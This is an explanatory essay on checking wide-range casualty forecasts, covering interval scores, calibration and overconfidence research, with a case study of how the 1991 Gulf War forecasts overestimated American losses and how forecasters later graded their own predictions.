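# How wide-range forecasts of war and catastrophe deaths compare with what happened

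## How a casualty range is made and how it is checked

A casualty forecast is an estimate of how many people a war, epidemic or other disaster will kill or injure, made before the event or in its early stages. Governments use these forecasts to plan hospital beds, vaccine stocks and troop reserves, and legislators and newspapers use them when debating whether to go to war. Because the toll depends on events nobody can foresee in detail, forecasters often give a low and a high figure instead of one number. A wide-range forecast is one in which the two figures are far apart, often by a factor of ten or more. In military usage "casualties" means both the killed and the wounded, so a reader who takes a casualty figure for a death toll may overstate the deaths several times over.

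The statement that a coming war will leave "between 100 and 5,000 dead", which uses the two ends of a forecast published before the 2003 Iraq War, is too incomplete to check properly. A reader needs to know whose deaths count: one army's, both armies', or those of civilians too. The reader also needs to know the period, because the same range can be right for the weeks before a capital falls and badly wrong for the years of occupation that follow. The statement may also be a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition is met, such as "if the government orders an invasion" or "if no vaccine arrives within a year". If the condition isn't met, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong. Finally, the range needs a probability. A toll of 6,000 would be a moderate surprise if the forecaster meant that the range had a 90% chance of containing the toll, but it would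 prove her wrong if she meant that the range was certain to contain it.

A forecast can specify all of this in a sentence or two. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) invited research teams to predict the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count of deaths in armed conflicts involving a state, for each country and each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams submitted samples from a probability distribution, so the probabilities were explicit too.

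### Four ways of producing a range

Analysts produce many ranges by running a model several times with different assumptions. A military planner may start with the size of each force, the days of fighting and a daily loss rate. An epidemiologist may start with the share of people who catch a disease and the share of those infected who die. If between 10% and 60% of a country's 10 million people will catch a new virus, and it kills between 0.1% and 1% of those it infects, the low figures give 1,000 deaths and the high figures give 60,000. The high estimate is 60 times the low one because the sixfold range in infections multiplies the tenfold range in the death rate.

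The low end of that range combines the best values of both inputs, and the high end combines the worst. Both inputs are less likely to be that extreme together than either one is to be that extreme. If each input had a 90% chance of falling within its range, and if the inputs varied independently with logarithms that followed a bell curve, the death toll would have a 90% chance of falling between about 1,800 and 33,000, where the high end is roughly 18 times the low end. Without this second calculation, an analyst can say what toll follows from each set of assumptions, but not how likely the toll is to fall between those results.

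A quicker method is to scale up or down from a past event. If the attacker in an earlier campaign lost one soldier in every 1,000, a forecaster might expect about 150 deaths in an army of 150,000. The range comes from the choice of precedents. Including a harder war, with 20 deaths per 1,000, widens the forecast to between 150 and 3,000. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the old wars resemble the new one.

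Statisticians fit a probability distribution to the recorded tolls of many past events and read off the values that bound, say, its middle 90%. Drauz and Becker's entry in the VIEWS challenge took evenly spaced quantiles (the values below which given shares of the observations fall) from each country's recent record of deaths. The method is easy to follow, but as Hegre and colleagues note, it cannot predict a change of trend. More elaborate models reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. In an earlier VIEWS competition, even sophisticated machine-learning models tended to miss the outbreak of conflict in previously peaceful places, and a rule that always predicted "no change" beat most of them on common measures.

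The remaining method is to ask experts. An expert may name two numbers directly, or an interviewer may ask for the low end and the high end as separate questions. In a dissertation on overconfident estimates, Haran divides the span of possible values into bins and has the expert assign a probability to each. The interviewer then calculates an interval from those probabilities. The other methods also require judgement, since somebody has to choose the infection rate, the precedent, or which wars are comparable.

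### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. A scenario range runs between the results of different assumptions about how events unfold, and has no probability attached. "Between 1,000 and 60,000 deaths" could be either kind of range, and readers can't tell which if a journalist drops the word "scenario".

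Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from traces in wastewater, computes it for a given date as the proportion of places whose interval contained the actual figure. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Readers can therefore measure sharpness as soon as a forecast is published, but they can check calibration only after the deaths have been counted. Gneiting and Raftery say a forecaster should aim to make forecasts as sharp as possible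 while keeping them calibrated.

Neither quality is much use alone. A range from zero to the population of the Earth will contain any death toll. An exchange under a forum post by the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern shows that a forecaster can even achieve exactly 90% coverage with ten useless intervals, if nine run from zero to infinity and the tenth is so absurd that it misses. For the same reason, the TU Delft course page *Which score do you think is more important?* uses both a calibration score and an information score for experts, and describes high scores on both as desirable.

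Ranges without a stated probability are harder to check. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, publishes some price forecasts as ranges without specifying how confident it is in them. *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) reviews attempts to test these ranges. In one study of livestock forecasts from 1982 to 2002, the market price fell inside the range 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. The cattle figure would be far too low for 90% intervals but fairly close for 50% intervals, and the Department had not specified either level. Researchers who tested its corn and soybean ranges had to choose benchmark levels themselves. Readers of a casualty range with no stated probability have the same problem, with far fewer outcomes to count.

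### The interval score

A fair comparison of two ranges has to put width and misses on one scale. Gneiting and Raftery introduced a rule that does so, the interval score. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, and call the outcome x. The score is:

- (u − l), if x lies between l and u;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x), if x falls below l;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u), if x falls above u.

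A lower score is better in this form. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards that a forecaster tries to maximise, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature uses the opposite convention.

The factor 2/α sets the penalty for a miss. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each death by which the toll lies outside the interval adds 20 penalty points. For a 50% interval it adds 4. With this factor, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the central interval that she believes, with equal chances of a miss on each side. If she raises her low end by one death, the narrower interval removes one point for certain, but she gets 2/α more points whenever the toll falls below the low end. These effects balance when the probability of such a low toll is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same reasoning applies to the high end. Statisticians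 call a scoring rule proper when a forecaster cannot expect to gain by stating anything other than her real opinion.

In an invented example, two analysts give 90% intervals for deaths in the same war. Range A runs from 100 to 5,000 and range B from 500 to 1,500. The war kills 400 people. Range A contains the toll, so its penalty is only its width, 4,900 points. Range B is 1,000 deaths wide and misses by 100, so its penalty is 1,000 + 20 × 100 = 3,000. Range B therefore scores better when the score is calculated in deaths, even though it misses the toll.

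Now measure the same distances in base-10 logarithms, which treat the step from 100 to 1,000 as equal to the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The width of A becomes log(5,000/100), or about 1.70. The width of B becomes log(1,500/500), about 0.48, and its miss becomes log(500/400), about 0.097, which the factor of 20 turns into 1.94. B's total is about 2.42, and the wide hit wins. Other outcomes give the following scores:

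| Deaths in the war | A, in deaths | B, in deaths | A, in logarithms | B, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4,900 | 6,000 | 1.70 | 6.50 |
| 400 | 4,900 | 3,000 | 1.70 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 4,900 | 1,000 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 4,900 | 31,000 | 1.70 | 6.50 |

A toll of 250 is half of B's low end, and a toll of 3,000 is twice its high end. Scoring on the logarithm of deaths penalizes these two misses equally, while scoring on the number of deaths penalizes the high miss five times as much.

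The choice of scale matters most when tolls span several orders of magnitude, as the tolls of wars and epidemics do. A forecaster who does not know whether a war will kill hundreds or tens of thousands is unsure of the order of magnitude, and measuring error in deaths captures that uncertainty poorly. It also lets one large war dominate an average score. If a war kills 200,000 people and the high end of a 90% interval was 5% too low, the penalty is 200,000 points. If a war kills 10,000 people and the high end was 1,000, too low by a factor of ten, the penalty is smaller, at 180,000 points.

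There are also arguments for scoring forecasts on counts instead of logarithms. A hospital planner needs to know how many people will need beds, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Hegre and colleagues went back to counts after an earlier competition that used logarithms, partly because the usual remedy for zeros, adding one to every figure, is arbitrary. This matters when zeros are common, and in their data 87% of all country-months had no conflict deaths. A range of 0 to 50 deaths has a logarithmic width of 1.71 if the scorer adds 1 to each end and 2.70 if the scorer adds 0.1. The problem disappears for a major war whose toll is certain to run into the hundreds. A forecaster's best interval is the same on both scales, with 5% of her probability on each side, but the scale changes how heavily different mistakes count.

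Which range scores better also depends on the stated probability. If A and B were 80% intervals, a miss would add 10 points per unit instead of 20, and B's logarithmic score would drop to 1.45, better than A's 1.70. B scores better than A at any stated probability below about 84%. The interval score therefore cannot settle an argument about a scenario range, because the formula needs a value for α, and a critic who supplies one afterwards may be choosing the result.

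Epidemic forecasters usually publish several intervals for each date, so they have extended the interval score to cover several intervals at once. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score, which combines the interval scores at several levels with the error of the median forecast. They wrote for users of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Contributors submitted these forecasts as intervals, but the logarithmic score, a common alternative, needs a complete probability distribution. The weighted score approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which rates a whole distribution, and it splits into a measure of sharpness and separate penalties for forecasting too high and too low. *EpiFlow* calls the weighted score the de facto standard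 of the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) computes it from eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, and also reports the simple interval score at 80%. A war forecast published as a single range can be scored only with the simple interval score.

Scores from different wars are not directly comparable, because some wars are easier to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery describe the meteorologists' remedy, a skill score that sets a forecast against a reference:

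skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score)

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, the reference forecast gets 0, and anything worse than the reference gets a negative score. In weather forecasting, the reference is usually the historical record for the place and season, and the equivalent for a war would be the spread of tolls in comparable wars. If range A were such a reference, B's skill at a toll of 400 would be 0.39 when scored in deaths and −0.42 when scored in logarithms. A drawback is that skill scores of this form are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

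### How many outcomes a verdict needs

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for ten unrelated events, there is a 35% chance that all ten intervals contain the outcome. The chance that exactly nine do is 39%, eight 19%, and seven 6%, which leaves about 1.3% for six or fewer. A record of six out of ten is therefore strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow. Eight out of ten is unremarkable, and ten out of ten does not show that the intervals were too wide.

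Ten events are usually enough to identify a bad forecaster but not a mediocre one. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the actual death toll only half the time, the probability of six or fewer hits in ten is 83%. If they contain it 70% of the time, the probability is 35%, so the forecaster will probably go undetected.

One war provides very little evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated. If one forecaster is calibrated and another's 90% intervals contain the actual death toll only half the time, a hit is 1.8 times as likely from the calibrated forecaster, which barely distinguishes the two. A miss is more informative because it is five times as likely from the other forecaster. But calibrated forecasters also miss one war in ten, and when dozens of people publish forecasts, some of the good ones will be among those who missed.

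Collecting more forecasts of the same war adds only limited evidence about whether the ranges are reliable, because analysts read the same intelligence and share assumptions, such as whether the defending army will fight. If five calibrated analysts erred independently, all five of their 90% intervals would miss once in 100,000 times. If one shared assumption drives every forecast, all five miss together one time in ten, and the five misses are no stronger evidence than one. Coverage across many regions in one week of an epidemic has the same problem, because one wave can push the figures in every region outside their ranges at once.

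Hegre and colleagues had far more data than a single war offers, but they still considered one year of outcomes too little for a stable evaluation. They therefore also asked each team to forecast every year from 2018 to 2023, using data that stopped in October of the year before. Those extra years add outcomes but also carry a risk, because the modellers already knew how the years had turned out. For the real test, the teams had to submit their forecasts by 23 June 2024, a week before the forecast period began, and the organisers published a description of the models and the scoring method before any result could be known.

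A forecaster who states a full distribution can learn more from each outcome, because it shows the size of the error as well as whether the outcome fell inside the range. The forum post *Use Normal Predictions* includes its author's forecast of COVID-19 deaths in Denmark by 2022, a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000. The toll was 3,200, about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean and outside the 95% interval of roughly 5,200 to 24,800. The post recommends expressing every error in units of the standard deviation that the forecaster stated. If the errors over many forecasts are twice as large as the stated deviations implied, the intervals should have been twice as wide.

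### Why people state ranges that are too narrow

Laboratory evidence gives good reason to suspect that ranges based on human judgement are too narrow. In an experiment that Alpert and Raiffa first reported in 1969, students gave 98% intervals for uncertain quantities, and the true value fell outside 42% of the intervals instead of 2%. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 matters of general knowledge, such as the height of Mount Everest. The intervals contained the right answer 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide, and the best-calibrated participant would have needed them five times as wide.

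Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster cite a study by Russo and Schoemaker in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries. The intervals contained the true value between 38% and 58% of the time, much like those of laypeople. The managers may still have known more, since someone who makes smaller errors but also states narrower intervals can be right only as often as a novice.

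How people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the true value. In an experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they stated the interval directly, and 57% of the time when they judged the low and high ends separately. Haran reports that his method of assigning probabilities to bins reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that part of the overconfidence comes from people varying the width of their intervals erratically, but the main cause is that they systematically make them too narrow. Some intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

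Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people avoid widening their ranges because they are trading accuracy against informativeness. A wider range is more likely to be right, but it gives the listener less information. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference. For one question, they saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the correct answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. About 90% chose 140–150, even though only the wider range contained the correct answer. In an earlier version of the design, reported in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), participants played a senator who compares two aides' estimates with the truth and decides which aide to consult in future.

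Yaniv and Foster expressed the trade as a formula. If t is the truth, m the midpoint of the interval and g its width, the estimate's demerit is

L = |t − m| / g + c · ln(g)

and people prefer the estimate with the lower L. The first term is the error relative to the precision that the speaker claimed, and the second is a charge for vagueness. According to Isengildina and Mattos, the 1995 work put the trade-off coefficient c at 0.74. With that value the range 140–150 gets 1.4 + 1.70 = 3.10 and the range 50–300 gets 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15, which agrees with the participants' choice.

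L can reward a forecaster for giving an interval that she knows is wrong. If the midpoint is off by a known amount, L is lowest when the width equals the error divided by c, or about 1.35 times the error. The interval extends only half that width on each side of the midpoint, so it misses the true number. For example, a forecaster who knew that her midpoint was 100 deaths too high, but kept it, would get the best score with an interval about 135 deaths wide. Dorst and Mandelkern, who build on the same idea, designed their own measure to avoid this. L describes what listeners like, but a proper score is better for judging a forecast.

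Even so, the majority's preference for a narrow range that just missed was defensible. If both UN estimates are read as 90% intervals, the interval score gives 140–150 a penalty of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 points and 50–300 a penalty of 250, so the narrow range does better. If they are read as 95% intervals, the narrow range's penalty rises to 370 and the wide range does better.

In a later test, people gave more weight to whether a range contained the true value. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 economics students what they would pay for forecasts of a share price, compared with a reference forecast priced at 30 dollars. The students would pay about 4 dollars more for a range that contained the final price. They would pay less for wider ranges and for larger errors relative to width, but coverage mattered most. The sample is small, and people may well care more about coverage when they imagine spending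 their own money than when they compare answers to a quiz.

Psychologists usually treat narrow intervals as a sign of overconfidence. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who guess try to balance accuracy and informativeness, and their forum post applies this to intervals. People give intervals of nearly the same width whether the experimenter asks for 75% or 99% confidence. In one study, participants gave ten 90% intervals each and then estimated that about six of their ten were right. On this account, they were offering useful guesses rather than misjudging probabilities. A reader of the post objected that people who understand the request and have a reason to be calibrated would still be making a mistake. The reply was that most experiments give them no such reason, and that rewarding hits encourages wide intervals while rewarding narrowness encourages narrow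 ones. The interval score would supply the missing incentive because it penalizes both misses and width, weighted so that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting their honest intervals.

The pressure to give narrow ranges is probably strongest where people know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise to make their answers. People need at least moderate knowledge to find an answer that is both informative and likely to be right. Participants who lacked it often gave a precise answer they did not trust rather than a vague one, although some answered "don't know" when the experimenters allowed it. That option is of little use to an analyst interviewed on television before a war. Yaniv and Foster add that listeners reward an informative answer at once but can reward an accurate one only when the outcome is known, which for a war may take years.

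Even when an interval is too narrow, its width indicates the likely error. Across the three experiments in the 1997 paper, wider intervals went with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82, and the typical error was about 0.7 to 1.1 times the interval's width. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a sign of how far off its midpoint may be, rather than as a pair of limits. On this reading, a range of 500 to 1,500 deaths suggests an error of up to about 1,000 around a best guess of 1,000, so a toll of 400 would not be very surprising. However, the ratio comes from quiz questions with settled answers, and errors in war forecasts may well be larger.

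## The 1991 Gulf War: forecasts that were almost all too high

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Over the next five months the United States assembled an army in Saudi Arabia to drive the Iraqis out, and analysts inside and outside the government estimated how many Americans would die in an attack. The air campaign began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 38 days. The ground attack began on 24 February and lasted four days and four hours. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* cites the official count of 615 American casualties, with 148 killed in action and 467 wounded. Another 235 Americans died outside combat.

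Most of the forecasts below come from a second post on the same site, The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*. The institute continues the work of one of the forecasters, Trevor Dupuy, a retired Army colonel and military historian. Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer were political scientists. Joshua Epstein was an analyst at the Brookings Institution, and his exact figures appear in The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991). Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, summarized its hearings and added his own estimate in *The Military Option* (1991), a week before the war.

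| Date | Forecaster | Method | US losses forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, according to *U.S. News & World Report* | Defense Department computer war games, according to the press | "between 20,000 and 30,000 dead and wounded soldiers" |
| November 1990 | Posen | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead, up to a worst case of 10,000 |
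| December 1990 | Medical staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war | Unknown | 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed |
| December 1990 | Epstein | His own computer model of combat | 3,344 to 16,059 casualties, including 1,049 to 4,136 killed |
| 13 December 1990 | Dupuy | Attrition model based on past battles | 1,800 casualties (300 dead) from air attack alone, 9,000 (1,500) with an encircling ground attack, 18,000 (3,000) with a frontal one |
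| 8 January 1991 | Aspin | Judgement after the hearings | Most likely 3,000 to 5,000 casualties, including 500 to 1,000 or so dead |
| 15 January 1991 | Mearsheimer | Comparison of the two armies' quality, without a model | Fewer than 1,000 killed in combat |
| Mid-February 1991 | Army Personnel Command | Unknown | 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat |

Everyone in the table who forecast total casualties in a ground war overestimated them. Posen's low figure was 6.5 times the actual number, and Epstein's was 5.4 times. The medical staff's figure for deaths was 47 times too high. Including the 235 non-combat deaths doesn't change the result, since the total of 383 dead is still little more than a third of Epstein's lowest figure for deaths.

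Mearsheimer's forecast of "fewer than 1,000" dead was right, but it was also the least specific, since it would have been just as correct with ten deaths as with 900. It was still informative because it excluded most of what the other forecasters expected. In a passage that Aspin quotes, Posen had also allowed that with surprise, skill and luck, the campaign might leave fewer than 1,000 dead and 3,000 to 4,000 wounded. He was right about the deaths in that case, but his figure for the wounded was at least six times too high.

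Aspin came closest to attaching probabilities to his figures. He rated the prospects for a rapid victory as high, and the chances of a "bloodless" victory from the air and of 10,000 to 20,000 casualties as small. The war followed his middle scenario, in which ground forces would retake Kuwait within a month against little or moderate resistance, but casualties were well below the 3,000 he had forecast for it.

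Some of the most frightening numbers in the press are harder to judge. The Center for Defense Information, a Pentagon watchdog, predicted 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded if the coalition drove to Baghdad. The coalition never attempted this, so the forecast was never tested. A newspaper columnist predicted 20,000 to 30,000 *killed*, but *U.S. News* had given the same range for dead and wounded combined.

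### How Dupuy's model produced a range

Dupuy's forecast is the most useful to examine because he published separate figures for each plan of attack. He first presented them to the House Armed Services Committee on 13 December. Aspin's list of witnesses and Dupuy's *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991) both confirm this, although his institute's posts are inconsistent about whether it was a House or a Senate committee. A fuller version appeared in a book four days before the war.

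According to The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War*, Dupuy's firm began its calculation by using public sources to estimate that there were 310,000 American troops, 125,000 allied troops and 480,000 Iraqi troops.

It then adjusted these numbers for quality. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, an Army monograph (Anderson 2020), describes a model that compares force ratios and also attempts to account for leadership, morale, training and experience. Nobody can observe these directly, so Dupuy inferred them from which side won past battles, how many casualties it inflicted relative to its own, and how far it advanced. He rated American forces as twice as effective as Iraqi ones and expected air superiority to triple that advantage. Together these multiplied the ratio of 310,000 Americans to 480,000 Iraqis by six, from 0.65 to almost 4 to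 1.

The next inputs were the plan of attack and its duration. Dupuy considered five plans:

- "Colorado Springs" was an air campaign that might force a surrender by itself.
- "Bulldozer" was a frontal assault on the Iraqi defences.
- "Leavenworth" sent armoured forces around the western side and marines ashore in the east.
- "RazzleDazzle" added airborne troops to encircle the Iraqis completely.
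- "Siege" combined longer bombing with raids along Iraq's borders, followed by one of the three ground attacks.

Anderson explains that the model turned these inputs into losses by combining records of past engagements with Lanchester equations, in which each army's losses depend on the strength of the other. In the simplest version, dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA, where A and B are the numbers of troops on each side, and a and b are the numbers of enemies that one soldier in A and B, respectively, puts out of action per day. Doubling the estimate of B therefore doubles the predicted initial rate of loss in A.

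Finally, Dupuy said the results would probably be accurate to within 50% in either direction. The January figures were:

| Plan | Days | Total casualties | Killed | Wounded | Range with ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs | 10–40 | 380–630 | 190–315 | 190–315 | None given |
| Bulldozer | 10–20 | 10,190–11,290 | 1,858–2,068 | 8,332–9,222 | 5,335–16,645 |
| Leavenworth | 10–20 | 7,763–8,863 | 1,454–1,664 | 6,309–7,199 | 4,122–12,995 |
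| RazzleDazzle | 10–20 | 6,853–8,053 | 1,319–1,529 | 5,534–6,524 | 3,717–11,790 |
| Siege | 10–30 | 2,422–6,809 | 564–1,339 | 1,858–5,470 | 1,451–10,479 |

In these figures, casualties depend more on the plan than on the duration. Ten more days of Bulldozer add 1,100 casualties to the first 10,190, while choosing RazzleDazzle over Bulldozer avoids more than 3,000.

Six of the eight limits in the last column can be reproduced by holding air casualties fixed at 480 or 580 and applying the 50% only to ground casualties. Applying it to total casualties does not give the exact limits. If Dupuy's firm varied only ground casualties, it treated air losses as known, even though no American force had yet fought the Iraqi air defences.

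The margin also seems to cover only the model's error when its inputs are right. After the war Dupuy recalculated the ground campaign, assuming more damage from bombing, an Iraqi army taken by surprise, and a larger American advantage in effectiveness, and got 496 casualties. His preferred scenario before the war had given 5,759 for the whole campaign. Changing a few uncertain inputs had cut the estimate roughly tenfold, far more than a 50% margin covers. The institute adds that nobody can check the recalculation, because Dupuy's report leaves out the details.

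### Whether the air-only range was a hit

The actual total of 615 is below every range in the last column, the lowest of which starts at 1,451. It is within the range of 380 to 630 casualties for Colorado Springs, but that forecast is void. It applied only if the air force won the war without a ground attack, and the Iraqis did not surrender to the bombing.

The air-only figures were also too high for the air campaign itself. In March 1991 Dupuy counted 125 Americans killed in the war, about 95 of them in the ground fighting. That leaves about 30 deaths in the 38 days of bombing, compared with the Colorado Springs figure of 190 to 315. Dupuy's breakdown is rough (it has more wounded in the ground war than in the whole war), but it is unlikely to be wrong by enough to close that gap. The air-only figures agree with 615 only because an overestimate of air losses happens to equal the combined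 losses of both phases. Dupuy's testimony a month earlier would not have matched, because it put air casualties at 1,800.

The toll falls within the five plans' combined range of 380 to 16,645 casualties, but the high end of that range is 44 times the low end. Dupuy also did not present the plans as a single forecast. He recommended bombing first, then Siege, then RazzleDazzle if the Iraqis still held out, and the ranges for Siege and RazzleDazzle both missed the toll.

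### Why the forecasts were too high

Part of the error came from overestimating the number of Iraqi soldiers. The US Air Force's survey of the war, which the Dupuy Institute cites, put the Iraqi army in and near Kuwait at 336,000 in January, compared with 480,000 in Dupuy's calculation. Many units were under strength and many soldiers were on leave. During the bombing another 25% to 30% deserted and about 10% became casualties, leaving 200,000 to 220,000 men to face the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000 troops, while Dupuy had counted 435,000.

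These corrections explain only some of the gap. If American losses fell in proportion to the number of Iraqi troops, as they initially do in the simple Lanchester equations, replacing 480,000 with 210,000 would reduce Dupuy's forecast of 5,759 casualties to about 2,500, which is still four times the actual number.

The bombing also lasted longer than anyone had predicted. Aspin expected about a week of attacks on strategic targets, then two or three weeks against Iraqi troops. Anderson found that the military's own orders called for an air campaign of 14 to 19 days. The extra weeks of bombing cut supply lines and destroyed equipment and morale. In the Los Angeles Times article *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, operations chief for the Joint Chiefs, admitted that the Pentagon had not known how effective the air war would be.

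The largest error was probably about whether the Iraqis would fight. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that modellers had predicted the air campaign accurately but most had greatly overestimated ground casualties. They could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade radar but not whether a soldier would surrender. Epstein told reporters that the Iraqis had not resisted, so his "model of war" did not apply. This defence would make his range conditional on Iraqi resistance after the fact. The press had reported it as a forecast of American losses without that condition.

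Some observers also recognized before the war that the Iraqi army might collapse. A week before it began, Aspin named Iraqi soldiers' ability to withstand sustained bombing as a key uncertainty. He reported that Egypt's president had a very low opinion of the Iraqi army, and that the retired general William DePuy expected its weaker troops to "fade away" if the attacks were quick and devastating. A 90% interval should have been wide enough to include that outcome.

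Past wars were a poor guide to the size of the collapse. Kuhn (1992), in *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, applied the casualty rate of the most successful earlier offensives to the American divisions in the Gulf. At 3 casualties per 1,000 troops per day, a force of 150,000 would have had about 4,500 casualties in ten days. The actual figure was about 13% of that, so even a forecast based on the best precedent would have been more than seven times too high. Kuhn added a new category, the "disintegrated front", and argued that the war extended his earlier patterns and so confirmed them. But he added the category only after seeing the result, so the war is weaker support for the patterns than he claimed.

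The Dupuy Institute thinks the early official estimates very likely assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, preferred to go around the Iraqi defences with two Army corps, and President George H. W. Bush's administration approved his plan. But this change cannot explain why estimates were more than thirty times too high. In his testimony, Dupuy forecast only twice as many casualties for a frontal attack as for an encirclement. Central Command's medical staff and the Army's personnel planners also kept forecasting 20,000 casualties after the plan had changed.

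The planning tables then in use could easily produce a figure of that size. One Army manual that Anderson reproduces lists daily battle losses for a division in contact with the enemy, drawn mainly from the First World War and Korea. The rates for attacking a defended position are 3.8% on the first day and 1.9% on each later day. For a fortified zone, they are 6.3% and 3.2%. If 150,000 soldiers were all in contact for five days, with losses replaced, the rates for a defended position would give about 17,000 casualties and those for a fortified zone about 29,000. Anderson does not say that the personnel planners did this calculation, but it shows that they could have reached 20,000 casualties using ordinary planning factors, without judging whether Iraqi soldiers would stay in their trenches.

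Two analysts at the research organisation RAND had already criticised the Pentagon's reliance on such tools. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the department's approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed", and thought that only structural changes in management and concept could correct it. Modellers took the phrase "the base of sand problem" from their paper, which they wrote in March 1990 and updated in mid-February 1991, before the ground attack, so its result could not have influenced them. Military analysts paid attention to their criticism after the models performed poorly.

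### Defending the forecasts

One defence of the forecasters is that they were broadly correct in expecting a short war. Stars and Stripes (December 1990) reported that Army computer models supported the administration's promise of an overwhelming victory. Posen expected about 20 days of ground fighting, Epstein 15 to 21, and Mearsheimer a week or less. This was valuable information for a member of Congress who feared another Vietnam.

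Posen and Epstein also overestimated duration, predicting ground campaigns about four to five times too long. Dupuy's forecast of a 30-to-42-day war was close to the actual length of about 42 days, but only because he predicted too little bombing and too much ground fighting, and the two errors cancelled out. They did not cancel out in his casualty forecast, because ground fighting is much deadlier per day than bombing.

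A stronger defence of the high estimates is that they helped keep the toll low. The Dupuy Institute says concern about casualties was part of why the administration approved the flanking attack. If so, the estimate for a frontal assault was useful, and nobody can call it wrong because that assault never took place. This defence covers the early figures but not forecasts made after the plan changed, including the medical staff's December forecast of 20,000 casualties.

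Those later figures also did some harm. According to Anderson, the Army Reserve prepared 10,000 hospital beds and called up all or part of 24 hospital units. The Army later cancelled contracts worth $111 million, and the Navy cancelled $212 million in fuel contracts, although this was partly because the war was shorter than planned. Government Executive reports that some American units advanced too cautiously because their models and exercises had featured enemies who fought to the death. Medical planners still have good reason to prepare for more casualties than they expect, since empty beds do much less harm than a shortage, but it is a mistake to let a figure for hospital capacity circulate as a forecast of deaths.

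### Selective memory and self-grading

Days after the ceasefire, Dupuy told The Seattle Times that events were turning out exactly as he had said. The newspaper pointed out that he had predicted at least 1,300 American deaths. In his March review, he claimed that nobody had made a more accurate forecast, and compared his forecast of 5,759 casualties with the columnist's forecast of 20,000 to 30,000 killed. He left out Mearsheimer, who had been right about deaths, and Posen, whose low figure of 4,000 casualties was closer to the actual number than his own.

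His institute was much more candid in a later assessment. It called the estimates too high, identified their faulty inputs, credited Mearsheimer, and noted that once the air campaign was under way, Dupuy himself said his figures were probably too high. Yet elsewhere on its site, The Dupuy Institute lists the 1991 war among three operations whose casualty rates it predicted correctly, alongside Bosnia and the later Iraqi insurgency. Beyond loyalty to its founder, the institute has an interest in how his forecast is judged, because defence ministries and companies have bought his model.

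Anderson has no such stake, but his monograph makes Dupuy's forecasts look more accurate than they were. He credits Dupuy with telling Congress that casualties would not exceed 2,000, whereas Aspin's account from the time gives 1,800 for bombing alone and 9,000 for bombing and an encircling attack. Anderson also takes a January figure of 3,337 casualties, for a war of 30 to 42 days, and scales it down to a five-day ground war. The result, 540, is within about 4% of the 519 casualties he uses as the actual number. But Dupuy had to predict the length of the war too, so correcting it afterwards removes much of the error in his forecast.

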